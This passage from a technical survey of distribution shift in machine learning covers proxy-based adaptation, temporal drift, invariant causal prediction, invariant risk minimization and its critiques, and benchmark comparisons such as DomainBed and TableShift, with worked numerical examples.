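If U was never recorded, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues require two other variables in the source data. One is a *proxy*, a noisy indicator of the group, such as a patient's region as a sign of income. The other is a *concept*, which carries the influence of the inputs on the label within each group, such as a doctor's summary of an infection. Within a group, the proxy is independent of the inputs, so any association between them must come from the mixing of groups. Comparing this association across labels lets the learner separate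 the groups. The learner can't tell which group is which, but the formula doesn't require that information.

The method requires the number of groups to be limited. The inputs and proxies must each have at least as many distinct values as there are groups, and the groups must differ enough in their effects on the observed variables. Every group in the target must also occur in the source.

Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, avoid recovering the groups at all. In one version, they replace the concept with data from several source domains. Suppose two hospitals have labelled patients with the same input, and a proxy test flags 90% of those with the hidden factor and 10% of the others:

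| | Have the factor (hidden) | Flagged by the proxy | P(Y=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Hospital B | 30% | 34% | 45% |
| Target | 10% | 18% | Unknown |

From A to B, the flagged share falls by 16 points and P(Y=1) falls by 10. From B to the target, the flagged share falls by another 16 points, so P(Y=1) should fall by another 10, to 35%. This is correct, and the learner found it without seeing the factor or knowing the proxy's error rates. The relation is a straight line because both columns are averages over the same two groups. A single hospital would give only one point, which is not enough to determine the line.

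Tsai and colleagues call the function that links the proxy to the label a *bridge function*. With k hidden groups, a learner needs at least k source domains and a proxy with at least k values, and the domains must mix the groups in sufficiently different ways. The learner also needs the proxy in the target data, which the method of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues does not require. If the hidden variable is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general.

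A proxy may fail to distinguish some of the groups. For example, an inspector may give two drone manufacturers the same rating. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, prove that the target prediction can still be identifiable if the learner treats such groups as one and the mix of merged groups differs enough between domains. They also assume that, for a given input, each merged group has the same average outcome in every domain. This assumption could fail if the two manufacturers' drones perform differently and their shares change between domains. The learner can't test it directly because the groups are hidden.

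## Domain shift and temporal shift

A hospital's model is subject to domain shift when another hospital adopts it, and to temporal shift when the original hospital keeps using it for five years. Either can involve covariate, label or concept shift, because the patients may be older, the disease may be more common, or the rule for diagnosing it may be different. The shift between US census records from 2010 and 2017 is temporal regardless of what changed between those years.

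In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) produce all of these kinds of shift with one mechanism. They generate artificial datasets from causal models, in which variables influence one another through weighted connections, and let a few of the weights change over time. The kind of shift depends on which connections change. If the inputs cause the label, changing a connection into the inputs gives covariate shift, while changing one from the inputs to the label gives concept shift.

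### A change in how the inputs are measured

"Domain shift" has two meanings. In Storkey's chapter of the 2009 book, it means that the underlying quantity stays the same but its measurement changes, for example because of a new camera or unit. Let Z be that quantity, such as a patient's temperature. The source data contain f(Z), the target data contain g(Z), and the joint distribution of Z and Y is the same in both.

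The change can be undone if f and g are known and neither gives the same reading for two different values of Z. A target reading x then comes from the value g⁻¹(x), which the source would have recorded as f(g⁻¹(x)), so

Q(Y | x) = P(Y | f(g⁻¹(x)))

If the source hospital used Celsius and the target hospital uses Fahrenheit, the target's readings can be converted to Celsius. A reading of 102.2 becomes 39, and the old model works as before. Without the conversion, the two hospitals' readings would not overlap, and reweighting could not help. The mismatched monitors in Butler and colleagues' sepsis example are also a shift of this kind.

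Data recorded in one form can sometimes be converted to another but not back. A clinic that records height and weight can calculate body mass index for a model that uses it, but a clinic that records only the index can't use a model that needs height and weight, because many combinations of the two give the same index.

If nobody knows f and g, a learner can sometimes work out the conversion from unlabelled data. Suppose both thermometers give higher readings for hotter patients, and temperatures have the same distribution at both hospitals. Each percentile of the target readings then corresponds to the same percentile of the source readings. But if the target hospital has more patients with a fever, the learner will mistake this difference in patients for a difference in thermometers. With several inputs, even identical populations may not be enough to determine the conversion. Two independent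 standard normal inputs have the same joint distribution after any rotation, so a learner can't tell from unlabelled data whether they were rotated.

### A new domain from the same family

Most current authors use "domain shift" more broadly. Each domain e has its own joint distribution P_e, the learner has data from some domains, and the target is a new domain. This definition allows cat and dog labels to be swapped in the new domain, so the learner has to assume some link between the domains.

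One common assumption is that the domains are drawn at random from a larger population of domains. Garg, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Learn to Expect the Unexpected*, study a model of this kind in which the domains' inputs need not overlap. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, add only one assumption about how the domains are related, which is that some single classifier does acceptably well in all of them, with an error of at most 30%, say. Other classifiers may do better in particular domains.

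Under these assumptions, the number of domains matters as the number of examples does in ordinary learning. Suppose a model fails at a quarter of all hospitals. The chance that it works at all five of five randomly chosen hospitals is 0.75⁵, or 24%, and collecting data from more patients at those hospitals doesn't change that. It takes 11 hospitals to bring the chance below 5%.

A learner that chooses among many models needs more domains, because one may do well on every training domain by luck. Dwork and colleagues measure this risk with the *domain shattering dimension*, the largest number of domains for which the available models can produce every possible pattern of success and failure. A success is an error below one threshold, and a failure is an error above a slightly higher one. They prove that the number of training domains needed grows in proportion to this dimension, up to logarithmic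 factors. If the gap between the thresholds is α, the dimension is at most of order d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of a model class. So a class that is simple enough to learn from one distribution is also learnable across domains, if one of its models does well in all of them.

Their goal is a low error in nearly every domain, which is stricter than a low average error. A model with an average error of 25% could be always right in three quarters of the domains and always wrong in the rest.

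The weak point is the assumption that domains are drawn at random. Five teaching hospitals in one city are not a random sample of the world's hospitals, so the theory gives no guarantee for a rural clinic. Some researchers instead assume that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains, which makes the problem a subpopulation shift. Others assume that known types of transformation relate the domains, which is close to Storkey's meaning of domain shift. Still others assume that some part of the distribution is the same in every domain, and many methods for training on several domains look for that part.

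### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

In temporal shift, the domains are points in time, and the learner trains a model on data up to the present and uses it later. Change can be *sudden*, as when a factory replaces a sensor with one calibrated differently. It can be *gradual*, as when a sensor slowly wears out, or *recurring*, as when flu returns every winter. Gama and colleagues reserve "gradual" for a period in which the old and new patterns alternate, and call a steady drift "incremental".

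Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, replace these loose categories with measurements. For a change between times t and u, they define:

- *Magnitude*: the distance between the distributions at the two times, D(P_t, P_u).
- *Duration*: the time that passes, u − t.
- *Rate*: how fast the distribution is changing at a given moment. The average rate is the total distance that the distribution travels along the way, called the path length, divided by the duration.

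In a hypothetical example, a website predicts whether a bank will approve a loan. Applicants' credit scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the bank approves everyone above a cut-off, which is 4.0 in year 1 and rises by 0.5 each year. This is concept shift, because the distribution of scores stays the same while the bank's decision for some scores changes.

Each rise changes the decision for 5% of applicants, so the total variation distance between one year and the next is 0.05. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. From year 1 to year 4, the magnitude is 0.15, the duration is three years and the average rate is 0.05 per year. If the bank had raised the cut-off to 5.5 overnight, the magnitude would be the same but the rate would be far higher. If it raised the cut-off over three years and lowered it again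 over the next three, the magnitude over the whole period would be zero, but the path length would be 0.30 and the average rate would still be 0.05 per year.

### Extrapolating a trend

The website's four years of data can be treated as four domains, but their time order also makes it possible to look for a trend. The table compares three models trained on years 1 to 4, assuming plenty of data. The pooled model uses the middle of the range of cut-offs that fit all four years equally well.

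| Model | Cut-off used in year 5 | Error in year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all years pooled | 4.75 | 12.5% |
| Latest year only | 5.5 | 5% |
| Cut-off as a straight line in time | 6.0 | 0% |

The straight line does best because the bank keeps raising its cut-off by the same amount. If the bank stops at 5.5, the latest-year model makes no mistakes and the straight line gets 5% wrong. If the bank goes back to 5.0, the straight line gets 10% wrong and the latest-year model gets 5% wrong. The past data fit all three of these futures equally well.

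*Temporal domain generalization* applies the same idea to models with millions of parameters. Some versions predict only the next period, while others, as *FreKoo++* (2026) explains, must produce a model for any future moment. Earlier methods learned how all the trainable parameters change, which takes too much memory for large networks. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, keep the weights of a pretrained network fixed and add a correction that depends on time:

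ΔW(t) = B F(t) A, where F(t) = exp(tM)

The matrices A and B stay fixed over time, and only the small square matrix F changes. Since exp((t + 1)M) = exp(M) exp(tM), each unit of time multiplies F by the same matrix. The learner gets a model for a future date by putting that date into the formula.

Cai and colleagues first tested their method, LoTiC, on two interlocking crescents of points that rotate by 18° from one domain to the next. They trained on 15 domains and tested on the next five. With a 66-million-parameter network, the average error was 18.5% for plain training on all 15 domains, 12.7% for training on only the last one, 11.8% for the best earlier method and 0.6% for LoTiC. LoTiC's formula repeats the same step, which suits a constant rotation, so this test is close to its best case.

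They also predicted gender from American school yearbook photographs, training on 1930–1969 and testing on 1970–2013. With the smaller of two networks, the error was 13.8% for plain training, 11.7% for a network fine-tuned on each period in turn and 9.3% for LoTiC. LoTiC performed best in 14 of 15 settings overall, but for sorting news headlines into topics it lowered the error of the 66-million-parameter network only from 29.2% to 28.4%. The gains from Helli and colleagues' method also varied. It raised accuracy on future data from 66.5% to 75.4% on artificial datasets but only from 71.2% to 73.6% on real ones.

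Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) are more sceptical in *Temporal Generalization*. They compared the latest model with averages of past models and with a straight-line extrapolation of the parameters on news, scientific papers, satellite images and yearbook photographs. No method consistently beat the latest model. For news summarization, they used future data to choose the size of the extrapolation step, and the best step was often shorter than the observed trend implied, or went backwards. One difficulty is that very different parameters can give a network the same behavior, so a path through parameter space may not reflect a trend in the data.

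LoTiC reduces this problem by making every period share A and B. It beat successive fine-tuning, the nearest equivalent of the latest model, in all but one setting. So extrapolation can work on real data, at least when the data change as smoothly as hairstyles did over four decades. But Madaan and colleagues are right that extrapolation needs an assumption about how the data change, because without one the future can be arbitrarily different from the past.

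### Following change in small steps

If unlabelled data keep arriving, the learner can follow a gradual change instead of predicting it. Suppose one class has inputs between −1 and 1 and the other between 3 and 5, so a cut-off of 2 separates them. Both classes move up by 0.5 a year. After one year, the first class lies between −0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 3.5 and 5.5, so the old cut-off still labels every point correctly. The learner can train on these labels, move its cut-off to the middle of the new gap at 2.5, and do the same the next year.

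If a learner is not updated for eight years, the classes will by then lie between 3 and 5 and between 7 and 9, with the lower class exactly where the upper one used to be. The old cut-off therefore puts every point in the upper class, and training on those labels can't correct the mistake.

This procedure is called *gradual self-training*. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested it on yearbook photographs, with labels only for 1905–1935. The original model was 98% accurate on new photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969–1973. Self-training directly on the later photographs raised this to 77%, and going through the years in between raised it to 84%. Without regularization the gradual method also reached only 77%, because a model that already fits its own labels changes little when trained on them.

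Importance weighting requires the source and the final target to overlap. Kumar and colleagues do not need this overlap, but they assume that class frequencies stay fixed and that, within each class, no input moves further in one step than the margin between the model's boundary and the data. Even then, if each step covers half the margin, their bound on the loss grows at least fourfold per step. They also construct a case in which the loss itself grows exponentially. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) proves a much better bound under weaker assumptions.

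Gradual self-training doesn't help with every gradual shift. Kumar and colleagues found no benefit when they moved from source to target by mixing in a growing share of target images, because each new image was as far from the source as before. The method wouldn't help the loan website either. The scores look the same every year, so unlabelled applications contain no sign that the cut-off has moved.

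### Testing on the future

To estimate how a model will do in the future, developers have to train it on earlier data and test it on later data. Many instead shuffle all the data and hold out a random part, which puts every year in both the training and test sets. On a random test set from years 1 to 4, the website's pooled model has an error of 5% and the latest-year model 7.5%. In year 5 their errors are 12.5% and 5%, so the random split greatly underestimates the pooled model's error and ranks the two models in the wrong order. Training on years 1 to 3 and testing on year 4 gives errors of 10% and 5%, which are much closer to the year 5 results.

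In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models for tabular data. Excluding datasets with other faults, they found 53 that might drift over time, but only 15 of these had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered test. They then built a benchmark of eight industrial datasets with timestamps and compared four models on random and time-ordered splits of the same size. On the time-ordered splits, the models ranked differently, and XGBoost's lead over neural networks was smaller on most of the datasets. They suggest that XGBoost may have benefited on the random splits from information that leaks between training and test data from the same period.

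Developers also need a validation set to choose a model's settings. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that using the latest training data for validation generally gave worse results than choosing validation data at random. One reason is that the model then trains on older data. If the website sets year 4 aside, its pooled cut-off falls from 4.75 to 4.5, and the error in year 5 rises from 12.5% to 15%. Retraining on all four years after choosing the settings would avoid this increase.

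## Learning what stays the same across several domains

A developer with labelled data from several hospitals can look for variables that predict the label in the same way at all of them. A relation that holds at five hospitals may also hold at a sixth. Researchers call such a relation *invariant*. The developer is looking for inputs, or a representation of them, for which the hospitals differ only by covariate shift.

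### The causal argument

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, gave a reason to expect invariance. If we know all the direct causes of Y, then a change elsewhere in the system, such as in how common a cause is, doesn't affect how Y depends on them. In symbols,

Y = g(X_S, ε)

where X_S are the direct causes and ε is noise that is independent of them. The function g and the distribution of ε are the same in every domain, while the distribution of the inputs may change in any way.

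The argument holds only if nothing acts on Y except through its causes. This condition fails if, for example, a state changes its eligibility rules for food stamps, because g then changes. There must also be no hidden variable that affects both Y and its causes. Butler and colleagues note that age, occupation and socio-economic status all confound the link between smoking and lung cancer. If miners smoke more than other people and breathe in dust, the cancer rate among smokers depends on how many of them are miners. Finally, X_S has to contain every direct cause, since a partial list may not be enough.

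Peters and colleagues also allow a developer to create domains by splitting one dataset according to something that came before Y, such as year of birth. Splitting by Y or by one of its consequences can destroy the invariance.

### Testing every set of variables

Suppose X₁ is how much a patient has smoked, Y is lung damage, and X₂ is a breathlessness score from a questionnaire, each measured as a difference from its average. Smoking causes damage and damage causes breathlessness (the numbers are invented):

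Y = X₁ + noise with variance 1

X₂ = Y + noise with variance s

At hospital A, X₁ has variance 1 and s = 1. Hospital B is the same except that its patients' smoking habits vary more, so X₁ has variance 4. Hospital C is like A but uses a cruder questionnaire, with s = 3. The table shows the best linear prediction of Y from each set of variables, with its average squared error in brackets.

| Variables used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
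|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (5) | 0 (2) |
| Smoking | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) | X₁ (1) |
| Breathlessness | 0.67X₂ (0.67) | 0.83X₂ (0.83) | 0.4X₂ (1.2) |
| Both | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ (0.5) | 0.75X₁ + 0.25X₂ (0.75) |

*Invariant causal prediction*, the method of Peters and colleagues, works as follows:

1. For every set of variables, including the empty set, test whether the relation to Y is the same in all domains. One way is to fit a single regression to the pooled data and compare the mean and variance of its errors between domains.
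2. Keep the sets that pass.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every set that passed.

With data from A and B, two sets pass: smoking alone, and smoking with breathlessness. Smoking is in both, so the method correctly identifies it as a cause. With data from A and C, the empty set also passes, because Y has the same distribution at both hospitals, so the method identifies no causes. A change in an effect of Y can rule that variable out as a cause, but it doesn't identify the causes. With data from a single hospital, the empty set always passes.

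The method rarely reports a false cause. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes at least 95% of the time. The method reports only variables found in all the passing sets, so whenever the true set passes, every reported variable is a true cause. This holds however many sets there are and however similar the domains are, though the method reports fewer variables if the domains are too similar.

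Peters and colleagues give conditions under which the method finds all the causes in linear models with normal noise. It is enough that, for each variable except Y, some domain changes only that variable. A single extra domain is also enough if it changes the noise in all of these variables at once by random amounts. For some causal structures, a single change to one well-placed cause is enough.

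Exact coincidences can still hide a cause. Suppose Y is the sum of two causes plus noise, and the second cause is the negative of the first plus its own noise. If the noise in both causes is equally variable, fixing either cause at zero leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty set passes the invariance test.

Testing every set is slow, since 20 variables already give about a million sets. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) avoids most of this work. Its method scores a set by how much its regression coefficients and average squared error vary between domains. For each variable, an optimization algorithm finds the most nearly invariant set without that variable, discarding large families of sets without checking each one. If even that set is clearly not invariant, the variable must be a cause.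 In the paper's experiments, the method detected more true causes than invariant causal prediction did, while still controlling false discoveries.

### Invariant risk minimization

Testing sets of variables makes little sense for images, because no single pixel causes a label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed learning a representation instead. Their method, IRM, looks for a representation Φ of the inputs and a classifier w on top of it that solve

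minimize R(w∘Φ, P₁) + … + R(w∘Φ, P_m)

subject to: in every domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w

where w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. This is a two-level problem, because checking the constraint for any candidate Φ means solving a separate minimization in each domain. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average label given Φ(X) is the same in every domain, wherever the domains overlap. The noise in Y may differ between domains, which would make invariant causal prediction reject even the right set. The method of Zhang and colleagues also requires equal noise.

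The two-level problem is too hard to solve for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They fix w at the number 1, which makes Φ the whole predictor, and minimize the sum over domains of

R(Φ, P_e) + λ × [slope of R(w × Φ, P_e) at w = 1]²

If multiplying every output by 1.1 or 0.9 would lower the risk in some domain, the slope there isn't zero and the penalty is positive. The constant λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

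They tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for 5–9, but they flip it at random for 25% of the images, so even a model that reads every digit correctly is right only 75% of the time. They then colour each image red or green. The colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain. A rule that uses only the colour is therefore right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test domain.

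| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came close to the network that couldn't see colour, but the comparison favoured IRM because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by its accuracy in the test domain. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* When they drew the settings at random for both methods and used squared error as the loss, IRM still clearly beat ERM. But when they chose among the IRM networks by their results in the training domains, the chosen network did worse in the test domain than always predicting zero, which is halfway between the two labels.

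### Matching feature distributions

An older family of methods learns a representation Φ(X) whose distribution, P(Φ(X)), is the same in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this fails when class frequencies differ, for the same reason as in the earlier example with cats and dogs. If half the patients are ill at one hospital and 90% at another, a classifier that uses a matched representation and is perfect at the first can't exceed 60% accuracy at the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, which seems to be a mistake.) Without the matching, a classifier could be perfect at both hospitals.

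Other methods match the distribution of features within each class, P(Φ(X)|Y), which suits label shift. This would also have worked on the coloured digits, since the labels and digit shapes have the same frequencies in every domain. But it fails under covariate shift. In the earlier example, positive tests became more common while the chance of illness given each result stayed the same, so the share of ill patients who tested positive rose too. Matching within classes would therefore wrongly reject the test result as a feature.

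IRM keeps P(Y|Φ(X)) fixed, so it has the opposite weakness. After an outbreak, for example, it would reject coughing as a predictor of pneumonia, even though the disease still causes the same symptoms. Label shift causes this problem for every feature that gives only partial information about the label. Choosing between these methods means choosing which kind of shift to assume for the representation.

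### How many domains are enough

Data from hospitals A and B could not show whether a predictor should use breathlessness, because both sets containing smoking passed, but adding data from hospital C settled the question. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) simulates similar cases, in which two sets of features look invariant across two domains and a third domain rules one out. In one of these cases the larger set remains, so preferring the smaller set would have been a mistake.

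*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives general conditions that the domains must meet. Invariance must break if a truly invariant variable is left out or a spurious one is added, and spurious variables must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing invariant one.

That last kind of coincidence arises easily when there are many spurious features. Suppose two spurious features each have variance 1 within a class. At the first hospital, their averages are 2 and 1 for ill patients and −2 and −1 for healthy ones. At the second, they are 1 and 2 for ill patients and −1 and −2 for healthy ones. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum averages 3 for ill patients and −3 for healthy ones at both hospitals, with the same variance. IRM will use the sum because it passes the test and improves accuracy. Data from a third hospital would show that the sum is not invariant, unless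 the two averages there also happened to add up to 3.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that this pattern is general for linear representations of normally distributed features. Each domain adds one equation that a combination of spurious features must satisfy, and there are as many unknowns as spurious features. IRM therefore finds the invariant predictor if there are more domains than spurious features. Otherwise, except in special cases, it relies on spurious features. Some predictors that use only spurious features can then satisfy the constraint and have a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

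An earlier condition from Arjovsky and colleagues requires about d − r + d/r domains for inputs with d dimensions and a representation of rank r. For an image with 10,000 pixels and a representation of rank 100, that is 10,000 domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold is lower because it depends only on the number of spurious features, but few datasets are likely to have enough domains if there are hundreds of such features.

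The number of domains isn't all that matters. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how far the averages of the spurious features differ between domains, and call this difference γ. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. For one family of shifts, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

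1 / (number of domains × γ²)

Doubling the number of domains halves the data needed from each, and doubling the differences between domains cuts it to a quarter. The differences must also cover every spurious direction, since a feature that never varies can't be ruled out. As a rough check before training, Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring how much each feature's correlation with the label varies across domains.

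They also prove that identifiable features can be too hard to find. In some constructed problems with as few as two domains, an exhaustive search recovers the single invariant direction from a reasonable amount of data, but no fast algorithm can. The proof assumes that a related search problem is hard, and it concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that typical datasets are this hard.

### A spurious predictor with no penalty

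Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which adding more domains doesn't solve. They reduced the coloured digits to two bits, the digit's class and the colour, with labels of −1 and 1. The digit's class doesn't match the label for 10% of images, and the colour doesn't match the label for a share c that differs between domains.

Consider predictors that output a when both bits point to label 1, and b when only the digit does, with the signs reversed for label −1. For squared error, the penalty is zero in a domain if

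a²(0.9 − 0.8c) + b²(0.1 + 0.8c) = a(0.9 − c) + b(c − 0.1)

The invariant predictor, a = b = 0.8, satisfies this for every c, since it ignores the colour. But a predictor that depends heavily on the colour, with a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, also satisfies it for every c (up to rounding). In training domains with c = 0.2 and 0.25, its outputs of 0.96 are slightly too high and its outputs of 0.29 are too low. Multiplying both by the same number can't fix this, so the slope is zero. Full IRM would rule out this predictor, because it allows any function on top of Φ, including one that adjusts the two outputs separately.

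The spurious predictor also has a lower training loss than the invariant one, so the practical version of IRM selects it. In a test domain where the colour contradicts the label 90% of the time, half the average squared error is 0.18 for the invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for practical IRM. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRM did about as badly as ERM, not worse.

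With limited data, random variation makes the measured correlations differ slightly between domains, so there may be no predictor that is exactly invariant in the samples. In one two-bit example, changing the proportions by half a percentage point or less made the zero-penalty solution predict zero for every input. The penalty therefore can't be too strong for the amount of data, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

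For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and behaves like ERM everywhere else. With 100 spurious features, it can differ from the invariant predictor on as few as four in a million training examples, so its IRM penalty is almost zero. In a domain far from all the training domains, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations are reversed in that domain, it can be wrong almost every time. They conclude that IRM fails in the situation it was designed for.

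Kamath and colleagues reply that this construction needs training domains that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. They also prove that, for the full version of IRM, almost any two different domains are enough to identify every invariant predictor if there are finitely many possible inputs and the domains depend on a few parameters through a very smooth (analytic) function. Arjovsky and colleagues had found that two domains were often enough in practice, and had warned that a linear test might accept non-invariant predictors.

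These replies are a stronger defense of the principle than of the method people use. The construction for nonlinear representations proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. But in the two-bit example, the practical penalty selects the wrong predictor even with plenty of overlap and only one spurious feature.

### What an invariant predictor gives up

A feature can be useful in most domains without being invariant. At hospitals A and B, smoking alone predicts lung damage with an average squared error of 1, and adding breathlessness halves it. At a new hospital whose questionnaire has noise variance s, the rule 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ has an error of (1 + s)/4. The invariant rule, which uses smoking alone, has a lower error only if s exceeds 3, more than triple its value at A and B. At hospital C, where s is 3, the two rules have the same error.

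The same is true of the coloured digits. Reading the digit gives at most 75% accuracy, so colour predicts the label better in any domain where the two match more than 75% of the time. If nine out of ten future domains had an 85% match and one had a 10% match, predicting from colour would average 77.5% accuracy. A developer who could not accept 10% accuracy in even one domain would still prefer to use the digit.

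Reddy and colleagues argue that relying only on relations that stay the same across domains often sacrifices too much accuracy, because hidden variables that affect both inputs and labels differ between real domains. This breaks the causal argument's premise, and the best predictor has to learn relations specific to each domain. In one simulation, a line fitted to the pooled data sloped the wrong way, and IRM also got the direction wrong. They also cite Nastl and Hardt's study of 16 tabular datasets, in which models that used every available variable did better than models restricted to causal ones, in both familiar and new domains.

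Butler and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion for healthcare. They favor building models around stable predictors because mixed shifts are common there. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Butler and colleagues would choose those predictors case by case, using knowledge of how each hospital produces its data. For example, someone who knows that a questionnaire is about to change has a good reason to drop it, even if it worked equally well at every training hospital.

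## How plain training compares with domain generalization methods

A developer with labelled data from several domains can ignore the domain labels, pool the data and train by ERM. For years, papers on domain generalization reported that specialised methods did better than ERM, but they used different networks, datasets and tuning, so their results were hard to compare. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine methods under the same conditions and found that ERM did about as well as any of them.

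### The DomainBed study

The test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. Two of them, the coloured digits and a set of rotated digits, are artificial. The other five contain pictures from different sources. In PACS, for example, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The eight methods compared with ERM included IRM, group DRO with domains as the groups, and several methods that match the distribution of features across domains, such as CORAL and MMD.

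Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and hidden domain, then repeated the study twice with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all. The table shows accuracy for five of the methods. The developer picks the best of the 20 networks by its accuracy on either held-out data from the training domains or labelled data from the hidden domain.

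| Method | All datasets, picked on training domains | All datasets, picked on test domain | Coloured digits, picked on training domains | Coloured digits, picked on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |

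"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" found that no method beat the average accuracy of plain training (ERM) by more than one point, whichever way the researchers selected the final networks. Their ERM also beat the best published averages on all four datasets they compared. On PACS it reached 85.7%, against 84.5% for the best earlier method. The researchers suspect this came from a larger network, more varied image distortions during training and careful tuning. They don't regard the result as refuting earlier work, because the same improvements might help some of the other methods too.

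### Choosing a model without target data

Choosing one of the 20 networks is itself a learning problem, because the developer has no target data to test them on. Suppose one network uses only the digit and another only the colour. In the training domains, the digit network is right 75% of the time and the colour network 85%, so a developer who chooses by accuracy in those domains will pick the colour network, which is right only 10% of the time in the test domain. Even if IRM produces the digit network among its 20, this rule rejects it.

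Another rule, *leave-one-domain-out cross-validation*, holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains. It assumes the target domain resembles a random draw from the same population as the training domains. It would also fail here, because colour is the better predictor in both training domains. In DomainBed, this rule lowered ERM's average accuracy from 67.0% to 63.8%, mostly because of a drop on the coloured digits.

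IRM's large advantage on the coloured digits therefore appears only when labels from the test domain are used to pick the networks. On the other six datasets, the IRM networks picked that way averaged 1.8 points below ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid way to compare methods, and they argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) still reports gains over ERM on DomainBed using networks picked on the test domain.

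Developers who have a few target labels can use them to choose between candidate rules. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for linear regression. In the lung example, the candidates would be the rule that uses only smoking and the rule that also uses breathlessness. With plenty of source data and a limited shift in the inputs, n target labels are enough to match the better candidate if the candidates' target errors differ by more than about 1/n, ignoring constants. Ordinary validation may need a difference of about 1/√n. With 100 labels, these thresholds are about 0.01 and 0.1. When the difference is smaller than 1/n, no algorithm can reliably exploit it.

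### Tabular data

Later benchmarks moved towards shifts that occur in real use. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, includes satellite images from later years than the training images. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from surveys, health records and other tables. They included only tasks on which a well-tuned model based on decision trees did significantly worse in the target. The losses varied enormously, as these examples show:

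| Prediction | What differs in the target | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | 34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Person has a diabetes diagnosis | Race | 4.5 |
| Household receives food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

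Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods, trying 100 settings per method on each task. None consistently beat the tree models. Some robust methods lost less accuracy between source and target, but mainly because they did worse on the source. A model that falls from 80% to 78% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 80%, but it is less accurate on both source and target, so the smaller gap is not a reason to prefer it.

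In TableShift, the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was larger where class frequencies had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), yet methods meant to protect against label shift often lowered accuracy. Rescaling predicted probabilities worked in RLSbench, but it uses unlabelled target inputs, whereas the TableShift methods had no target data.

Source and target accuracy also had a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and models. Gardner and colleagues infer that improving a model's accuracy on the source will probably improve it on the target. That may be true, but part of the correlation could arise because some tasks are easier than others on both source and target data.

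### Whether causal features transfer better

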